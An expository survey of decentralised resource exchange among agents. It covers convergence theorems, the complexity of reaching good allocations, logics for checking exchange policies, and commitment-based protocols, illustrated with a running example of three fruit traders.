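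The exceptions are exchanges that split into parts involving separate groups of agents. If agent 1 gives something to agent 2 while agent 3 gives something to agent 4, the pairs can act separately. Sandholm overlooked these exceptions in his version of the theorem, as did Endriss and colleagues in an earlier version of their own.

A protocol that limits the size or form of exchanges therefore can't guarantee the best outcome for all preferences, but it can for some kinds, most notably additive ones. With additive preferences, social welfare is the sum of each resource's value to its holder. If that sum is below its maximum, some agent must hold a resource that another agent values more. Selling the resource to that other agent benefits both, so one-item sales are enough to reach the maximum.

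The fruit traders have additive utilities, so this applies to them. Suppose Bob also has 1.50 in money and every sale is at that price.

| Step | Alice holds | Bob holds | Carl holds | Total value of fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | kiwi | mandarin, 1.50 | lemon | 3 |
| Bob buys the kiwi from Alice | 1.50 | kiwi, mandarin | lemon | 4 |
| Alice buys the lemon from Carl | lemon | kiwi, mandarin | 1.50 | 5 |
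| Carl buys the mandarin from Bob | lemon | kiwi, 1.50 | mandarin | 6 |

Each buyer pays 1.50 for a fruit they value at 2, and each seller gives up a fruit they value at 1, so both gain 0.50 from each sale. Bob ends up with his money back, and each trader has the same fruit as after the three-way exchange. The three transfers also no longer have to take effect together. If the traders stopped after the first sale, Alice would have 1.50 in place of a kiwi she values at 1.

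The additive case extends to resources that fall into groups of at most k, where only resources in the same group affect each other's value. Exchanges of up to k resources are then sufficient. But Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet proved that one-item sales are no longer guaranteed to be sufficient once the permitted utility functions go beyond additive functions and additive functions plus a constant.

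### What remains without money

The convergence theorem assumes that agents can always pay. On the way to the best allocation, an agent may need almost as much money as the difference in value between its initial and final bundles. Bob's 1.50 was enough for three traders, but Endriss and colleagues question the assumption of unlimited money in a theory about scarce resources.

If agent 1 holds a resource that it values at 4 and agent 2 values at 7, they cannot trade it without money, because agent 1 would lose by giving it up. The fruit traders cannot use one-item transfers either, because whoever gives a fruit away loses 1. Two-way swaps also fail, so only the three-way exchange is left. Larger rings have the same problem. In *Minimally rational reallocation of objects*, Ekici and Yenmez (2026) consider n agents in a ring who each own one object, like the next agent's object best and their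 own second best. Of the n! ways to give everyone one object (3,628,800 for ten agents), only two are individually rational: no trade, and the trade that includes everyone.

Endriss and colleagues prove a weaker convergence theorem for this setting. If agents keep making exchanges that hurt nobody and benefit at least one of them, they always end at a Pareto efficient allocation, because at any other allocation there is still an exchange they would accept. The final allocation may not have the highest total utility, and an early exchange can rule out a better allocation. For example, if Bob and Carl both want Alice's kiwi and she swaps with the one who values it less, the other may have nothing to offer the new owner. As in the setting with money, almost every form of exchange is necessary for some preferences.

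One-item transfers are sufficient without money if utilities are additive and every resource is worth either 0 or 1 to each agent. An agent then loses nothing by giving away a resource it values at 0. These conditions fit agents that need certain resources to carry out a plan and have no use for the rest.

A designer who cares most about the worst-off agent can use a different acceptance rule. Endriss and colleagues call an exchange equitable if it raises the lowest utility among its participants, and they prove that sequences of equitable exchanges end with the highest possible egalitarian welfare (the utility of the worst-off agent). In one of their examples, a swap changes two agents' utilities from 3 and 7 to 12 and 5. The lowest utility rises from 3 to 5, but the second agent loses 2 and, if self-interested, would refuse the swap without compensation. The rule therefore suits only systems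 whose members have agreed to follow it.

### How many exchanges it takes

Three agents dividing 20 resources have about 3.5 billion possible exchanges from any allocation, but only 40 of these transfer a single item. Restricting agents to one-item transfers makes each decision much easier, but can make the sequence of exchanges far longer.

Dunne illustrates this with two agents and four resources. Agent 2 starts with everything, and the best allocation gives resources 1, 2 and 4 to agent 1. Three transfers would be enough if the agents ignored their interests. But in this example only eight of the sixteen allocations have a positive total, and the only sequence of sales that always raises it gives agent 1 the following bundles:

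nothing → {1} → {1, 3} → {1, 2, 3} → {2, 3} → {2, 3, 4} → {2, 4} → {1, 2, 4}.

The total rises from 1 to 8 over seven sales. Resource 1 changes hands three times, and resource 3 goes to agent 1 and back.

The general construction treats each allocation as a corner of a cube with one dimension per resource, so that a one-item transfer moves along an edge. Dunne takes a long path on which no edge connects two corners that are not consecutive, which rules out shortcuts. Such paths were already familiar in coding theory. He sets the total utility to 1 at the first corner, 2 at the second and so on, and to 0 everywhere off the path. With m resources, where m is at least 7, the agents may then need at least

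(77/256) × 2ᵐ − 2

sales. For 20 resources this is 315,390, although 20 transfers would be enough without the requirement that each one raise welfare.

Dunne concedes that these utility functions are highly artificial, so he also examined the more natural case in which extra resources never lower a bundle's value. The bound for 20 resources falls to 613 but still grows exponentially with the number of resources. Limiting the number of participants in each exchange can also greatly increase the number of exchanges needed. Some reallocations that k agents could complete in one exchange take exponentially many if only k − 1 may take part at a time, and are impossible if only k − 2 may.

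Very long sequences also require very fine distinctions of value. If all utilities are whole numbers, each individually rational exchange adds at least 1 to the total, so the number of exchanges cannot exceed the difference between the highest total and the starting one. For the fruit traders, that limit is three. *Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* (2026) uses a similar argument for agents who swap positions in a network. Each of the n agents has at most n levels of utility, and the number of swaps grows no faster than n². The swaps stop when no two agents would both gain by swapping, but the resulting arrangement may not be the best one.

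### How hard it is to find a path

Before trying to reach a particular allocation through one-item sales, an agent may want to know whether a suitable sequence exists. Dunne and Chevaleyre proved in *Negotiation Can be as Hard as Planning* that this question is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Earlier work had shown only that it is NP-hard. Deciding whether agents can reach a best allocation from a given starting point is also PSPACE-complete.

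A central auctioneer must choose which bids to accept, which is NP-hard in general. Under the usual complexity assumptions, this is still easier than determining whether agents who make simple local sales will get stuck before they reach a good allocation. Replacing the auctioneer with local sales therefore does not necessarily save computation. The agents can trade without working this out first, but then they don't know whether they will get stuck.

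Deciding whether one-item sales lead to a best allocation from every starting point is easier, though the problem is coNP-complete and so still intractable in the worst case. A counterexample is an allocation where no single sale raises the total, together with a better allocation. With n agents and m resources, confirming that no sale raises the total means checking m(n − 1) possible sales. A designer who finds a counterexample knows that the protocol needs larger exchanges.

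Another option is to allow some sales that lower the total. If up to m such sales are allowed, the agents can always succeed by sending each resource directly to its final holder. Dunne left open whether far fewer such sales would be enough to succeed with a reasonably short sequence.

An allocation is envy-free if no agent prefers another's bundle to its own. *Reaching Fairness by Reallocating Goods* (2026) relates the problem of reaching such an allocation in at most k moves to a known hard problem, finding a small set that shares a member with every set in a given collection. In the proof's construction, the moves remove envy by spreading one agent's goods among others who value them at zero. No agent's utility rises, so self-interested agents would have no reason to make these moves.

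### Agents who wait or misreport

The convergence theorems assume that agents carry out every exchange from which all participants would gain. When valuations are private, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem implies that no pricing rule can guarantee this in general. The agents can then stop at an only locally optimal allocation, even though their protocol permits the exchange they need to improve it.

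An agent may also refuse a beneficial exchange because it expects a better one. *Pairwise Exchanges of Freely Replicable Goods with Negative Externalities* (2026) studies goods that agents can copy, so each party to an exchange gains a good and loses none. An agent's gain is 1 minus a penalty for helping a competitor. If the penalty is 0.7 for a close rival and 0.2 for a distant one, the agent gains 0.3 from trading with the close rival and 0.8 from trading with the distant one for the same good. An agent that expects an offer from the distant rival in a later round would do well to reject the close rival's offer now. It may also decline to trade a common good with someone who could later supply a rare one. Both refusals violate the convergence proofs' assumption that agents are short-sighted.

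Even agents that do not wait may fail to coordinate. In the model of *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025), each agent sets its own prices and proposes its own trades, and a transaction takes place only when two proposals match. Trade can then settle at an allocation that is not Pareto efficient, and the agents cannot reach some Pareto efficient allocations from their initial holdings. Endriss and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agents can find any acceptable exchange and agree on payments. Finding those payments is a separate research problem. *Decentralized Trading Networks* (2026) analyses agents that adjust their offers in small steps, and proves that this process cannot stall forever in a market with three possible trades.

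If each agent owns one object and money is unavailable, the agents can trade through a procedure called top trading cycles. Every agent points to the owner of its favourite object, possibly itself. This always creates at least one closed cycle, and each agent in a cycle receives its favourite object and leaves. The remaining agents repeat the process with the remaining objects. For the fruit traders, the first round produces the three-way exchange. An agent can never get a better object by misreporting its ranking, and no group could do better by trading only among themselves. But someone has to collect the rankings and find the cycles, so the agents act less independently than in local exchange.

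Ekici and Yenmez proved that this procedure is the only one that is truthful, individually rational and never leaves two agents who would both rather have swapped their original objects. It sometimes needs a cycle that includes every agent, so no procedure that limits cycles to fewer agents can have all three properties. Such limits are common in kidney exchange, where hospitals must coordinate simultaneous operations, but the theorem does not cover patients who are indifferent between compatible kidneys.

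If agents can only swap in pairs, there may be no stable set of swaps, even when everyone is honest. Suppose Alice has a kiwi, Bob a mandarin and Carl a lemon, and each likes their own fruit least. Alice likes the lemon best, Bob the kiwi and Carl the mandarin. If Alice and Bob swapped, Alice would get only her second choice and Carl would keep his lemon, so Alice and Carl would rather swap with each other. Bob could then offer Carl the mandarin, and Alice could win Bob back with the kiwi, which would return them to the first swap.

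## Exchange policies and the logic that checks them

The convergence theorems assume that agents somehow find the exchanges they would all accept. To automate the search, each agent can write an exchange policy, which lists the trades it would accept. A program can then test any proposed exchange against these policies without consulting the agents again.

In 2024 Ceragioli and colleagues designed a logic called CEL, in which a proof shows that an exchange satisfies the policies of everyone involved. *Policies for Fair Exchanges of Resources* (Ceragioli, Degano and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach with a policy language called MuAC, which is translated into a logic called MuACL. In both versions, the agents write their policies in isolation. The policies are hard to combine because each agent's conditions depend on what the others do.

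### Rules and agreements

The 2024 model starts from an exchange environment, which represents every possible exchange. Its states are the allocations, and an exchange leads from one state to another if all agents hold what they give away. The agents' wishes play no part yet, so there is an exchange from any allocation to any other, including one in which Alice gives Bob her kiwi and gets nothing back.

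Policies narrow this down. An exchange rule has the form

contribution ◁ payoff,

where the contribution is a collection of transfers that the agent is willing to make, and the payoff is a collection of transfers that it requires in return. A policy is a set of such rules. Each of the three fruit traders needs only one:

- Alice gives anyone a kiwi if she gets a lemon from anyone.
- Bob gives anyone a mandarin if he gets a kiwi from anyone.
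- Carl gives anyone a lemon if he gets a mandarin from anyone.

An agent can offer a gift through a rule with an empty payoff, or accept one through a rule with an empty contribution. Agents can also form a coalition with a joint policy, under which one member contributes resources in return for what another receives. No policy can commit outsiders to making transfers.

An agent accepts an exchange if what it gives and receives can be divided into applications of its rules. It can apply the same rule many times, but each application needs a separate contribution and a separate return. For example, if Alice's rule is to give one kiwi for one lemon, she must get two lemons for two kiwis.

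An exchange is an agreement if every transfer in it counts exactly once as someone's contribution and exactly once as someone's payoff. The test works like double-entry bookkeeping, and the three-way exchange passes it:

| Transfer | Contribution of | Payoff of |
|---|---|---|
| Kiwi from Alice to Bob | Alice | Bob |
| Mandarin from Bob to Carl | Bob | Carl |
| Lemon from Carl to Alice | Carl | Alice |

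A swap between Alice and Bob satisfies Bob's rule but fails because the mandarin Alice receives is not a payoff under any of her rules.

Counting each transfer only once prevents a fraud known as double spending. In another example from the 2024 paper, Alice's own policy offers Bob a lemon for a kiwi. Alice and Carl also have a joint policy, under which Carl gives a lemon to anyone who gives Alice a kiwi. Bob gives Alice one kiwi and collects a lemon from both Alice and Carl. Each policy seems satisfied when checked alone, because each check counts the same kiwi as payment for a different lemon. Nobody can detect this by looking at one policy and the transfers that concern it, so the test has to cover the whole exchange. The two lemons require two kiwis in return, and Bob gave only one. If he sent a second kiwi, the exchange would be an agreement.

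### Policies and utility

An agreement can still be bad for an agent whose owner wrote a bad policy. If utilities are additive, the owner can prevent this by checking, one rule at a time, that the agent receives at least as much value as it gives up. Every exchange the policy accepts is then individually rational for that agent. Alice's rule is safe because it trades a fruit she values at 1 for one she values at 2.

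The shortcut fails when the value of resources held together differs from the sum of their separate values. The agent in an earlier example values two resources at 2 and 3 separately but at 7 together. If it sells the first for 3, it goes from 7 to 6, since it keeps a resource worth 3 and a payment of 3. The shortcut shows a gain of 1 because it compares the payment with the first resource's separate value of 2.

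An owner also wants the policy to accept every individually rational exchange. Ceragioli and colleagues proved that a policy accepting exactly these exchanges always exists. Their construction tries every way of splitting each exchange into a contribution and a payoff, which is practical only for small collections of resources.

Even an ideal policy covers only the exchanges that the agent takes part in. If Alice cares who else owns lemons, perhaps because Bob competes with her, a sale of lemons from Carl to Bob can hurt her even though none of her rules apply to it. The guarantee that no agreement leaves anyone worse off therefore holds only if each agent is indifferent to how the others divide what it doesn't own.

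### Using each assumption once

Ordinary logic is badly suited to describing ownership because an assumption remains true after it is used. Suppose Alice has a kiwi, and that if she has a kiwi she can get a lemon. It follows that she can get a lemon, but also that she still has the kiwi.

In linear logic, a proof must use each assumption exactly once. Deriving the lemon uses up the kiwi. The proof cannot ignore an assumption either, so no fruit quietly disappears. CEL needs only a few symbols of this logic:

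| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k@A | Alice holds a kiwi |
| k@A ⊗ m@B | Alice holds a kiwi and Bob holds a mandarin |
| k@A ⊸ k@B | One transfer of a kiwi from Alice to Bob |
| !X | X is available any number of times, including zero |
| X ⊢ Y | There is a proof of Y from X |

Two kiwis, k@A ⊗ k@A, are not the same as one. Porello and Endriss explain the symbol ⊗ through a sale: someone who wants to sell A ⊗ B needs a buyer for both items, and a buyer for A alone will not do. A single transfer is then a very short proof,

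k@A, k@A ⊸ k@B ⊢ k@B,

which uses up both the kiwi in Alice's hands and the permission to move it.

### Promises that wait for each other

Alice offers her kiwi only on a condition, which creates a problem that Bartoletti and Zunino illustrate with two children in *A Calculus of Contracting Processes* (2010). One child will lend her toy airplane if she can borrow the other's bike, and he will lend the bike if he can borrow the airplane. Let a stand for "she lends the airplane" and b for "he lends the bike". With ordinary implication, their promises are written b → a and a → b. Both formulas are true if neither child lends anything, so they don't imply that any toy changes hands.

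Bartoletti and Zunino added a second kind of implication, which they call contractual and write as p ↠ q. It stands for a promise of q in return for p. What sets it apart is the axiom

(p ↠ p) → p.

Someone who promises to do a thing provided that it gets done has simply promised to do it. Contractual implications also chain, so b ↠ a and a ↠ b give b ↠ b, and b follows by the axiom. This meets the condition of the first child's promise, so a follows too.

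Longer circles work the same way. A client will click "pay" if the seller ships the item, the seller will ship it on receiving the money, and the bank will transfer the money if the client clicks "pay". The logic derives both the payment and the shipment from these three promises. Two contracts also match when one side promises more than the other requires, as when an airline offers a reservation and a free drink to anyone who pays, and a customer requires only the reservation in return for paying.

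Contractual implication would be useless in classical logic, where every statement is either true or false, because p ↠ q would be equivalent to q. The first child would then owe the airplane whatever the other did. Bartoletti and Zunino therefore built on intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is true or false. They also proved that no fixed combination of the standard intuitionistic connectives can express ↠.

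A promise can be unwise even if the logic can resolve the circle of promises it belongs to. In another example, three cutlery dealers sit down to dinner. Each owns many pieces of one kind, and nobody can eat without a complete set. If the first and third dealers each agree to trade one piece with the second, the second has a full set and starts eating. The first is still missing a piece and has no agreement with the third. A safer contract for the first dealer is to promise a piece to everyone in return for a complete set. If all three write their contracts this way, it follows in the logic that they can all eat.

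### Sharing access to things that do not run out

*MuAC* (Ceragioli, Degano and Galletta, 2020) was the first paper to apply the logic to policies, using it to control access to resources. In its example, research groups in a computer science department share data, software and computing power. Morty offers computing power to anyone who shares pictures with him. Nick offers pictures to anyone who shares something with a member of his group. When Morty requests one of Nick's pictures, a central program translates everyone's rules into contractual implications and looks for a proof that Morty should get access. The two offers depend on each other, but the program still finds a proof because each offer meets the other's condition. The program needs to know every user's policy, because a request can depend on the rules of people who are not party to it.

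Bart, a more recent language for the same purpose, does not use a theorem prover. *On Policies for Bartering Access to Resources* (Bettini, Pugliese and Tiezzi, 2025) explains it with an example in which couriers from rival companies share directions to hard-to-find addresses. A courier from RabbitService asks for addresses in Prato. The FastAndFurious courier's policy grants this in exchange for addresses in Pistoia or Lucca, so the evaluator generates a request for each. RabbitService has no rule for Pistoia, so the evaluator denies that request. RabbitService shares addresses in Lucca with other companies, but only in exchange for addresses in Prato.

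The evaluator would now have to request the Prato addresses again, and could loop forever. Bart avoids this by keeping a list of pending requests whose conditions it has already checked. When a new request matches one on the list, Bart treats it as granted, and both couriers get their addresses. The match need not be exact, so a pending request for addresses in Prato also satisfies a request for any address from the same courier to the same company. This rule does procedurally what the axiom (p ↠ p) → p does in a proof.

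In Bart, agents exchange access to resources without transferring ownership, so owners can change their policies at any time. Bettini and colleagues point out that a dishonest party could exploit this by relaxing its policy just long enough to get what it wants. They leave controlling such changes to future work.

A single act of sharing access can satisfy any number of conditions, because a courier who gives the Lucca addresses to one colleague can still give them to ten others. Using a single kiwi to satisfy several conditions, however, is the double-spending fraud. If k means "Bob gives Alice a kiwi", and l₁ and l₂ stand for the lemons that he gets from Alice and Carl, the three policies are k ↠ l₁, k ↠ l₂ and l₁ ↠ k. Bartoletti and Zunino's logic derives all three transfers from these policies, because once it has derived k it can use it any number of times. Consumable resources therefore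 require a version of contractual implication that follows the rules of linear logic.

### A proof for the three fruits

CEL has such a version, which can also be written ↠. It connects transfers, so Alice's rule becomes "a lemon transfer to Alice ↠ a kiwi transfer from Alice". It has two inference rules. One merges promises by adding up what they require on the left and what they offer on the right. The other puts a merged promise into effect, provided it offers exactly what it requires.

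For the fruit traders, let

- K = k@A ⊸ k@B, the transfer of the kiwi from Alice to Bob,
- M = m@B ⊸ m@C, the transfer of the mandarin from Bob to Carl,
- L = l@C ⊸ l@A, the transfer of the lemon from Carl to Alice.

The proof starts from the three policies and the initial allocation k@A ⊗ m@B ⊗ l@C. Alice's policy covers four cases, because either Bob or Carl could supply the lemon and either could receive the kiwi. The same goes for the other two policies. All twelve cases carry the symbol !, so a proof can take as many copies of each as it needs and ignore the rest. It takes one copy each of

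L ↠ K, K ↠ M and M ↠ L,

for Alice, Bob and Carl respectively. Merging them gives

L ⊗ K ⊗ M ↠ K ⊗ M ⊗ L.

The same three transfers now appear on both sides. Their order doesn't matter, so the promise takes effect and K, M and L become available. Each then applies once to the initial allocation. K replaces k@A with k@B, M replaces m@B with m@C, and L replaces l@C with l@A. The result is k@B ⊗ m@C ⊗ l@A, the allocation after the three-way exchange.

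Bob's fraud fails at the merging step. Let Kʹ be the transfer of his kiwi to Alice, and let L₁ and L₂ be the two lemon transfers. One copy of each policy gives

Kʹ ⊗ Kʹ ⊗ L₁ ↠ L₁ ⊗ L₂ ⊗ Kʹ,

which requires two kiwi transfers and offers one. The sides balance only if Bob applies his rule a second time, in return for Carl's lemon, and then he has to hand over a second kiwi.

Bartoletti and Zunino's logic can derive each half of a mutual promise separately, but CEL can derive only the whole exchange. CEL therefore has no proof in which Bob gives up the mandarin without the rest of the exchange.

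### A supplier with no stock

Many ordinary intermediaries cannot work under the rule that agents can give away only what they hold when an exchange begins. In the preprint of the MuAC paper, Ceragioli, Degano and colleagues (2024) give the example of a resource supplier, who has to take on a temporary debt.

Suppose a supplier called Dana owns nothing. Alice has two kiwis and will give both to Dana for a lemon. Carl has a lemon and will give it to Dana for one kiwi. Dana's policy accepts both trades. All contributions and payoffs balance, and the exchange would leave Alice with a lemon, Carl with a kiwi and Dana with a kiwi as profit. But the rule forbids the exchange because Dana promises a lemon and a kiwi without holding either at the start.

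The logic allows such exchanges once it includes a standard inference rule called cut. If one proof leads from X to Y and another from Y to Z, cut joins them into a proof from X to Z. In the example, the first proof moves the two kiwis to Dana. The second starts from that allocation and swaps one of the kiwis for Carl's lemon, and the third passes the lemon on to Alice. In many logics, cut shortens proofs without making anything new provable, and Bartoletti and Zunino showed that this holds for theirs. In CEL, however, leaving out cut stops agents from passing on something they have only just received.

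After the first of Dana's three steps, Alice has given up both kiwis and received nothing in return. Everyone's policy is satisfied only after the third step, so Ceragioli and colleagues allow debts only among agents who trust one another or have a trusted third party to supervise them.

### What the theorems guarantee

CEL's main theorem is that a proposed final allocation can be proved from the policies and a starting allocation exactly when some agreement leads from the starting allocation to the final one. This guarantee is relative to the policies as written. The proof also serves as a certificate, because an agent that distrusts the program that found it can check each step. The 2026 paper proves the corresponding result for MuAC. Translating MuAC policies into MuACL preserves their meaning, so an exchange respects the policies exactly when it has a proof in MuACL.

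Both logics are decidable, which means that some procedure always halts and correctly reports whether a proof exists. The procedure for CEL first works out how many times agents can apply each rule so that the transfers promised equal the transfers required. Suppose Alice has the rule L ↠ K, Bob has K ↠ M and Carl has M ↠ L, and they apply their rules x, y and z times respectively. Alice must promise as many kiwi transfers as Bob requires, so x = y. Likewise, y = z for mandarins and z = x for lemons. In the smallest nonzero solution, each agent applies their rule once, and all other solutions are multiples of this one. With more rules there are more equations, but a finite set of smallest solutions always generates the rest. Each smallest solution is a self-contained set of transfers that satisfies everyone who contributes to it.

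The remaining problem is about Petri nets, which consist of places that hold tokens and transitions that remove tokens from some places and add them to others. Here a place could stand for "kiwis held by Alice", with one token for each kiwi. The procedure checks whether the net's transitions can lead from the tokens of the starting allocation to those of the final one. Algorithms for this reachability problem have existed for decades.

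The procedure can still be slow. For Petri nets in general, the worst-case running time of deciding reachability grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Exchange problems such as the fruit traders' are more restricted, because the fruits only change hands and the number of allocations is finite. A program could list all the outcomes, but their number grows exponentially with the number of resources, and the equations for the policies can be hard to solve in whole numbers. The 2026 paper leaves the exact complexity of MuACL open. Bartoletti and Zunino's logic is PSPACE-complete even without consumable resources, although their theorem prover performed acceptably on the examples in their paper.

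Ceragioli and colleagues also asked whether the linear version of ↠ is necessary. They proved that it has no homomorphic encoding in the computational fragment of linear logic on which MuACL builds, meaning that no fixed pattern of standard symbols can replace every p ↠ q while leaving everything else unchanged. This is consistent with the decision procedure for CEL, which eliminates ↠ by solving equations that involve all the policies together. Its translation of Alice's rule therefore depends on Bob's and Carl's rules, whereas the theorem rules out translating each rule on its own.

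### Other uses of linear logic

Earlier researchers had used linear logic for negotiation, mostly by describing what agents want and leaving the program to work out what they would accept. According to Ceragioli and colleagues, James Harland and Michael Winikoff encoded agents' goals together with their offers, so that a proof identifies the outcomes that satisfy everyone. Peep Küngas and Mihhail Matskin studied agents that cooperate to solve problems. Each agent first looks for a proof that it can reach its goal with its own resources and abilities. If it can't complete the proof, it uses the unfinished part to work out what to ask of others.

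Porello and Endriss encode utility as a resource. If u stands for one unit of utility, an agent that values p and q together at 7 has the formula p ⊗ q ⊸ u⁷, where u⁷ means seven copies of u joined by ⊗. The social welfare of an allocation is the largest number of copies of u that can be derived from it. Because this approach values whole bundles, it can handle cases where a bundle's value differs from the sum of its items' values. It can also express choices that CEL cannot, such as "agent 3 gets p from agent 1 or from agent 2, but not from both". However, it assumes that everyone's utilities are known, and it cannot represent an offer that an agent makes without revealing its utilities.

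Nicolas Troquard applied linear logic to cooperative games, in which agents pool resources to reach their goals. He gave algorithms for deciding whether a group can act together in a way that satisfies all its members. He later studied how a central authority could change the equilibria of such a game by redistributing the resources beforehand.

An exchange policy requires less from an agent than any of these models, since the agent only has to list trades it would accept. The agent can also attach conditions unrelated to utility. For example, in *Automatic Fair Exchanges* (2022), an earlier account of MuAC, an owner can require that anyone requesting a resource be a friend.

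### Accepting is not bargaining

This simplicity leaves out negotiation. Suppose Alice's policy offers Bob a kiwi for 12 coins, and Bob's policy offers Alice 18 coins for a kiwi. Any price from 12 to 18 would suit both, but they have no agreement under the 2024 definition, because all 18 of Bob's coins must count as someone's payoff and Alice's rule accounts for only 12. If Alice added a rule that accepts coins as a gift, the price would be 18. If both instead listed every price they would accept, CEL would have a proof for each of the seven whole-coin prices from 12 to 18. The logic gives no basis for choosing among them, so something outside it has to settle the bargaining problem.

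Policies also have to be complete. If Carl's owner forgets the rule about mandarins, the three-way exchange can't be proved, even though it would benefit all three traders. Limits are harder to express than offers. An agent can apply its rules as often as its holdings allow, so if Alice has five kiwis and wants just one lemon, her rule still lets her trade away all five. Ceragioli and colleagues list negation and disjunction among the features they hope to add to CEL.

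Honesty matters for the reasons Myerson and Satterthwaite identified. Alice may leave the lower prices she would accept out of her policy, hoping for a higher one, and if her list starts at 19 coins, no deal can be proved. A program that holds all the policies could keep them confidential, but if Bob can read Alice's, he knows the lowest price she would take and has no reason to offer more.

Proving that an exchange satisfies the agents' policies does not carry it out. The 2026 paper shows how to run MuAC on a blockchain that exchanges digital tokens, where the program that checks an exchange can also carry it out. When agents deliver separately, each of them owes something to another after they agree, so they need a record of these debts that they can update as deliveries arrive.

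## Commitments as a record of who owes what to whom

A commitment records a single debt, such as the kiwi that Alice owes Bob once the fruit traders have accepted the three-way exchange. Singh and Chopra, in *Correctness Properties for Multiagent Systems*, write it as

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent).

In a commitment, the debtor promises the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. Alice's commitment, C(Alice, Bob, lemon, kiwi), means that she will send Bob the kiwi if Carl's lemon reaches her. This binds her to Bob, whereas her exchange policy only described trades she would accept.

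The creditor need not be the one who benefits. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh gives the example of a shipper who commits to a merchant to deliver a parcel to a customer. The customer gets the parcel, but the merchant is the creditor and can release the shipper from the promise.

### From private beliefs to public promises

Early designers of agent languages defined messages by the sender's state of mind. In Arcol, the France Télécom language on which FIPA-ACL was modelled, an agent may inform another of something only if the sender believes it and can establish that the receiver does not. This rule makes Arcol a poor fit for bargaining, because an agent would break it by bluffing or by closing a negotiation with a repeat of the agreed price, which the other side already knows.

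An outside observer cannot check conditions on an agent's beliefs. The agent's program may contain no list of beliefs, and two agents with identical lists can act differently if the rest of their code differs. The observer therefore cannot tell whether an agent accused of breaking the rules actually broke them.

Some researchers tried to explain promises between agents through mutual belief, in which each party believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Suppose Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera. Singh objects that if the commitment were a mutual belief, a doubt at the hundredth level would end it, although Bianca would still owe the camera. Agents also generally can't establish mutual belief through messages that can take any length of time to arrive. Bianca does not know whether her message has arrived, and if Alessia confirms it, Alessia does not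 know whether the confirmation has arrived.

In 1995 Cristiano Castelfranchi argued that a social commitment is more than an individual intention that several agents share. It is a relation between two agents that gives one an obligation and the other an entitlement. Singh went further and removed mental states from the definition. If a friend promises Singh a lift to the airport and does not turn up, the friend has broken the promise. Forgetfulness or an emergency may excuse the friend, but Singh can establish the breach without knowing why the friend didn't come.

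His other example is an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline is committed to every ticket holder, but it cannot have the goal of boarding them all. If 20 passengers miss the flight, it breaks no commitment. If more than 100 turn up, it compensates those left behind and still makes money on average.

Castelfranchi and Singh disagree about how a commitment begins. By Singh's account, Castelfranchi wants the creditor to accept it first, because otherwise an agent could "commit" to harming someone. Singh replies that a refusal would not stop a malicious agent, and that the victim can ignore the commitment or release the debtor. He also points out that a merchant's offer binds the merchant while the customer is still considering it, which a rule requiring acceptance does not explain. Singh's definition therefore suits commerce better, though it oddly records a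 threat as a debt to the person threatened.

An agent still needs private goals to decide what to do. The airline owes its passengers what it has committed to, but it decides how many tickets to sell in pursuit of profit. Singh accepts that a debtor is more likely to keep a commitment if it has a matching goal. In *Maintenance Commitments and Goals*, Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2014) combine the two in one framework, where goals describe an agent's behaviour and commitments describe its interactions with others.

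This division also affects how much detail belongs in a commitment. A merchant might commit to supply a particular type of cello string for a stated price, but it can choose whether to supply the oldest string in stock or the one nearest the ladder. A commitment to supply the oldest would be hard for the customer to check, and it would force every merchant who joined the system to track the age of its stock.

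### The life of a commitment

Suppose a bookshop offers Alice a novel for $12, which creates C(shop, Alice, $12, novel). The commitment can then change in several ways.

| Event | Who causes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Shop | The shop will owe the novel if Alice pays |
| Detach | Alice, by paying | The shop owes the novel unconditionally |
| Discharge | Shop, by delivering | The commitment ends, fulfilled |
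| Violate | Shop, by keeping the money and not delivering | The shop has broken its promise |
| Cancel | Shop | The commitment ends, unfulfilled |
| Release | Alice | The shop no longer owes anything |
| Delegate | Shop | Another debtor, such as a wholesaler, takes over the promise |
| Assign | Alice | Another creditor, such as Bob, takes over the claim |

A commitment can be discharged before it is detached. If the shop sends the novel before Alice pays, it has kept its promise early. Alice then owes the $12 only if she has made a promise of her own. The shop can violate its commitment only if there is a deadline, because without one it can always say it will deliver later.

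Singh lets debtors cancel commitments whenever they like, because the designer of a system of independent agents does not control what they do. The organisation in which the agents deal, such as eBay, is responsible for discouraging unfair cancellation. It might excuse a merchant who refunds the customer after a tsunami destroys the merchant's factory, but penalise one who cancels because the price has gone up.

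Yolum and Singh, in *Reasoning About Commitments in the Event Calculus*, define delegation as cancelling the old commitment and creating one with a new debtor. A shop that delegates an order to a wholesaler is then free of its debt even if the wholesaler never delivers. Singh adds that an agent can acquire a debt only through its own communication, so the wholesaler must have agreed beforehand to accept such orders.

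### A purchase from quote to receipt

The standard example in this literature is NetBill, a protocol for selling files over the internet. The merchant sends the encrypted file, and the customer replies with an electronic payment order. The merchant forwards this order and the decryption key to a trusted server, which transfers the money and issues a receipt containing the key. The merchant passes the receipt to the customer. The table follows Yolum and Singh in leaving out the banking steps.

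| Message | Commitments in force afterwards |
|---|---|
| Customer requests a quote | None |
| Merchant sends a quote | Merchant will send the file if the customer promises to pay on delivery; merchant will send the receipt if paid |
| Customer accepts | Merchant owes the file; customer will pay if it arrives; merchant will send the receipt if paid |
| Merchant sends the file | Customer owes the payment; merchant will send the receipt if paid |
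| Customer pays | Merchant owes the receipt |
| Merchant sends the receipt | None |

*Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, Yolum and Singh's 2002 paper on the same approach, counts a run as complete when no unconditional commitment remains. An unanswered quote therefore leaves no one in breach. If the customer pays and the merchant sends nothing more, the run is incomplete, and the outstanding commitment shows that the merchant is at fault.

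Traditional protocols list the permitted sequences of messages, so any departure from them is an error. Protocols based on commitments also let the parties reach the same result by other routes. The merchant can advertise by sending a quote that nobody requested. A customer who trusts the merchant, or doesn't care about the price, can accept without seeing a quote. The merchant can also send the file first, as a trial. The customer has then promised nothing, so they owe nothing, but the merchant will send the receipt only in return for payment.

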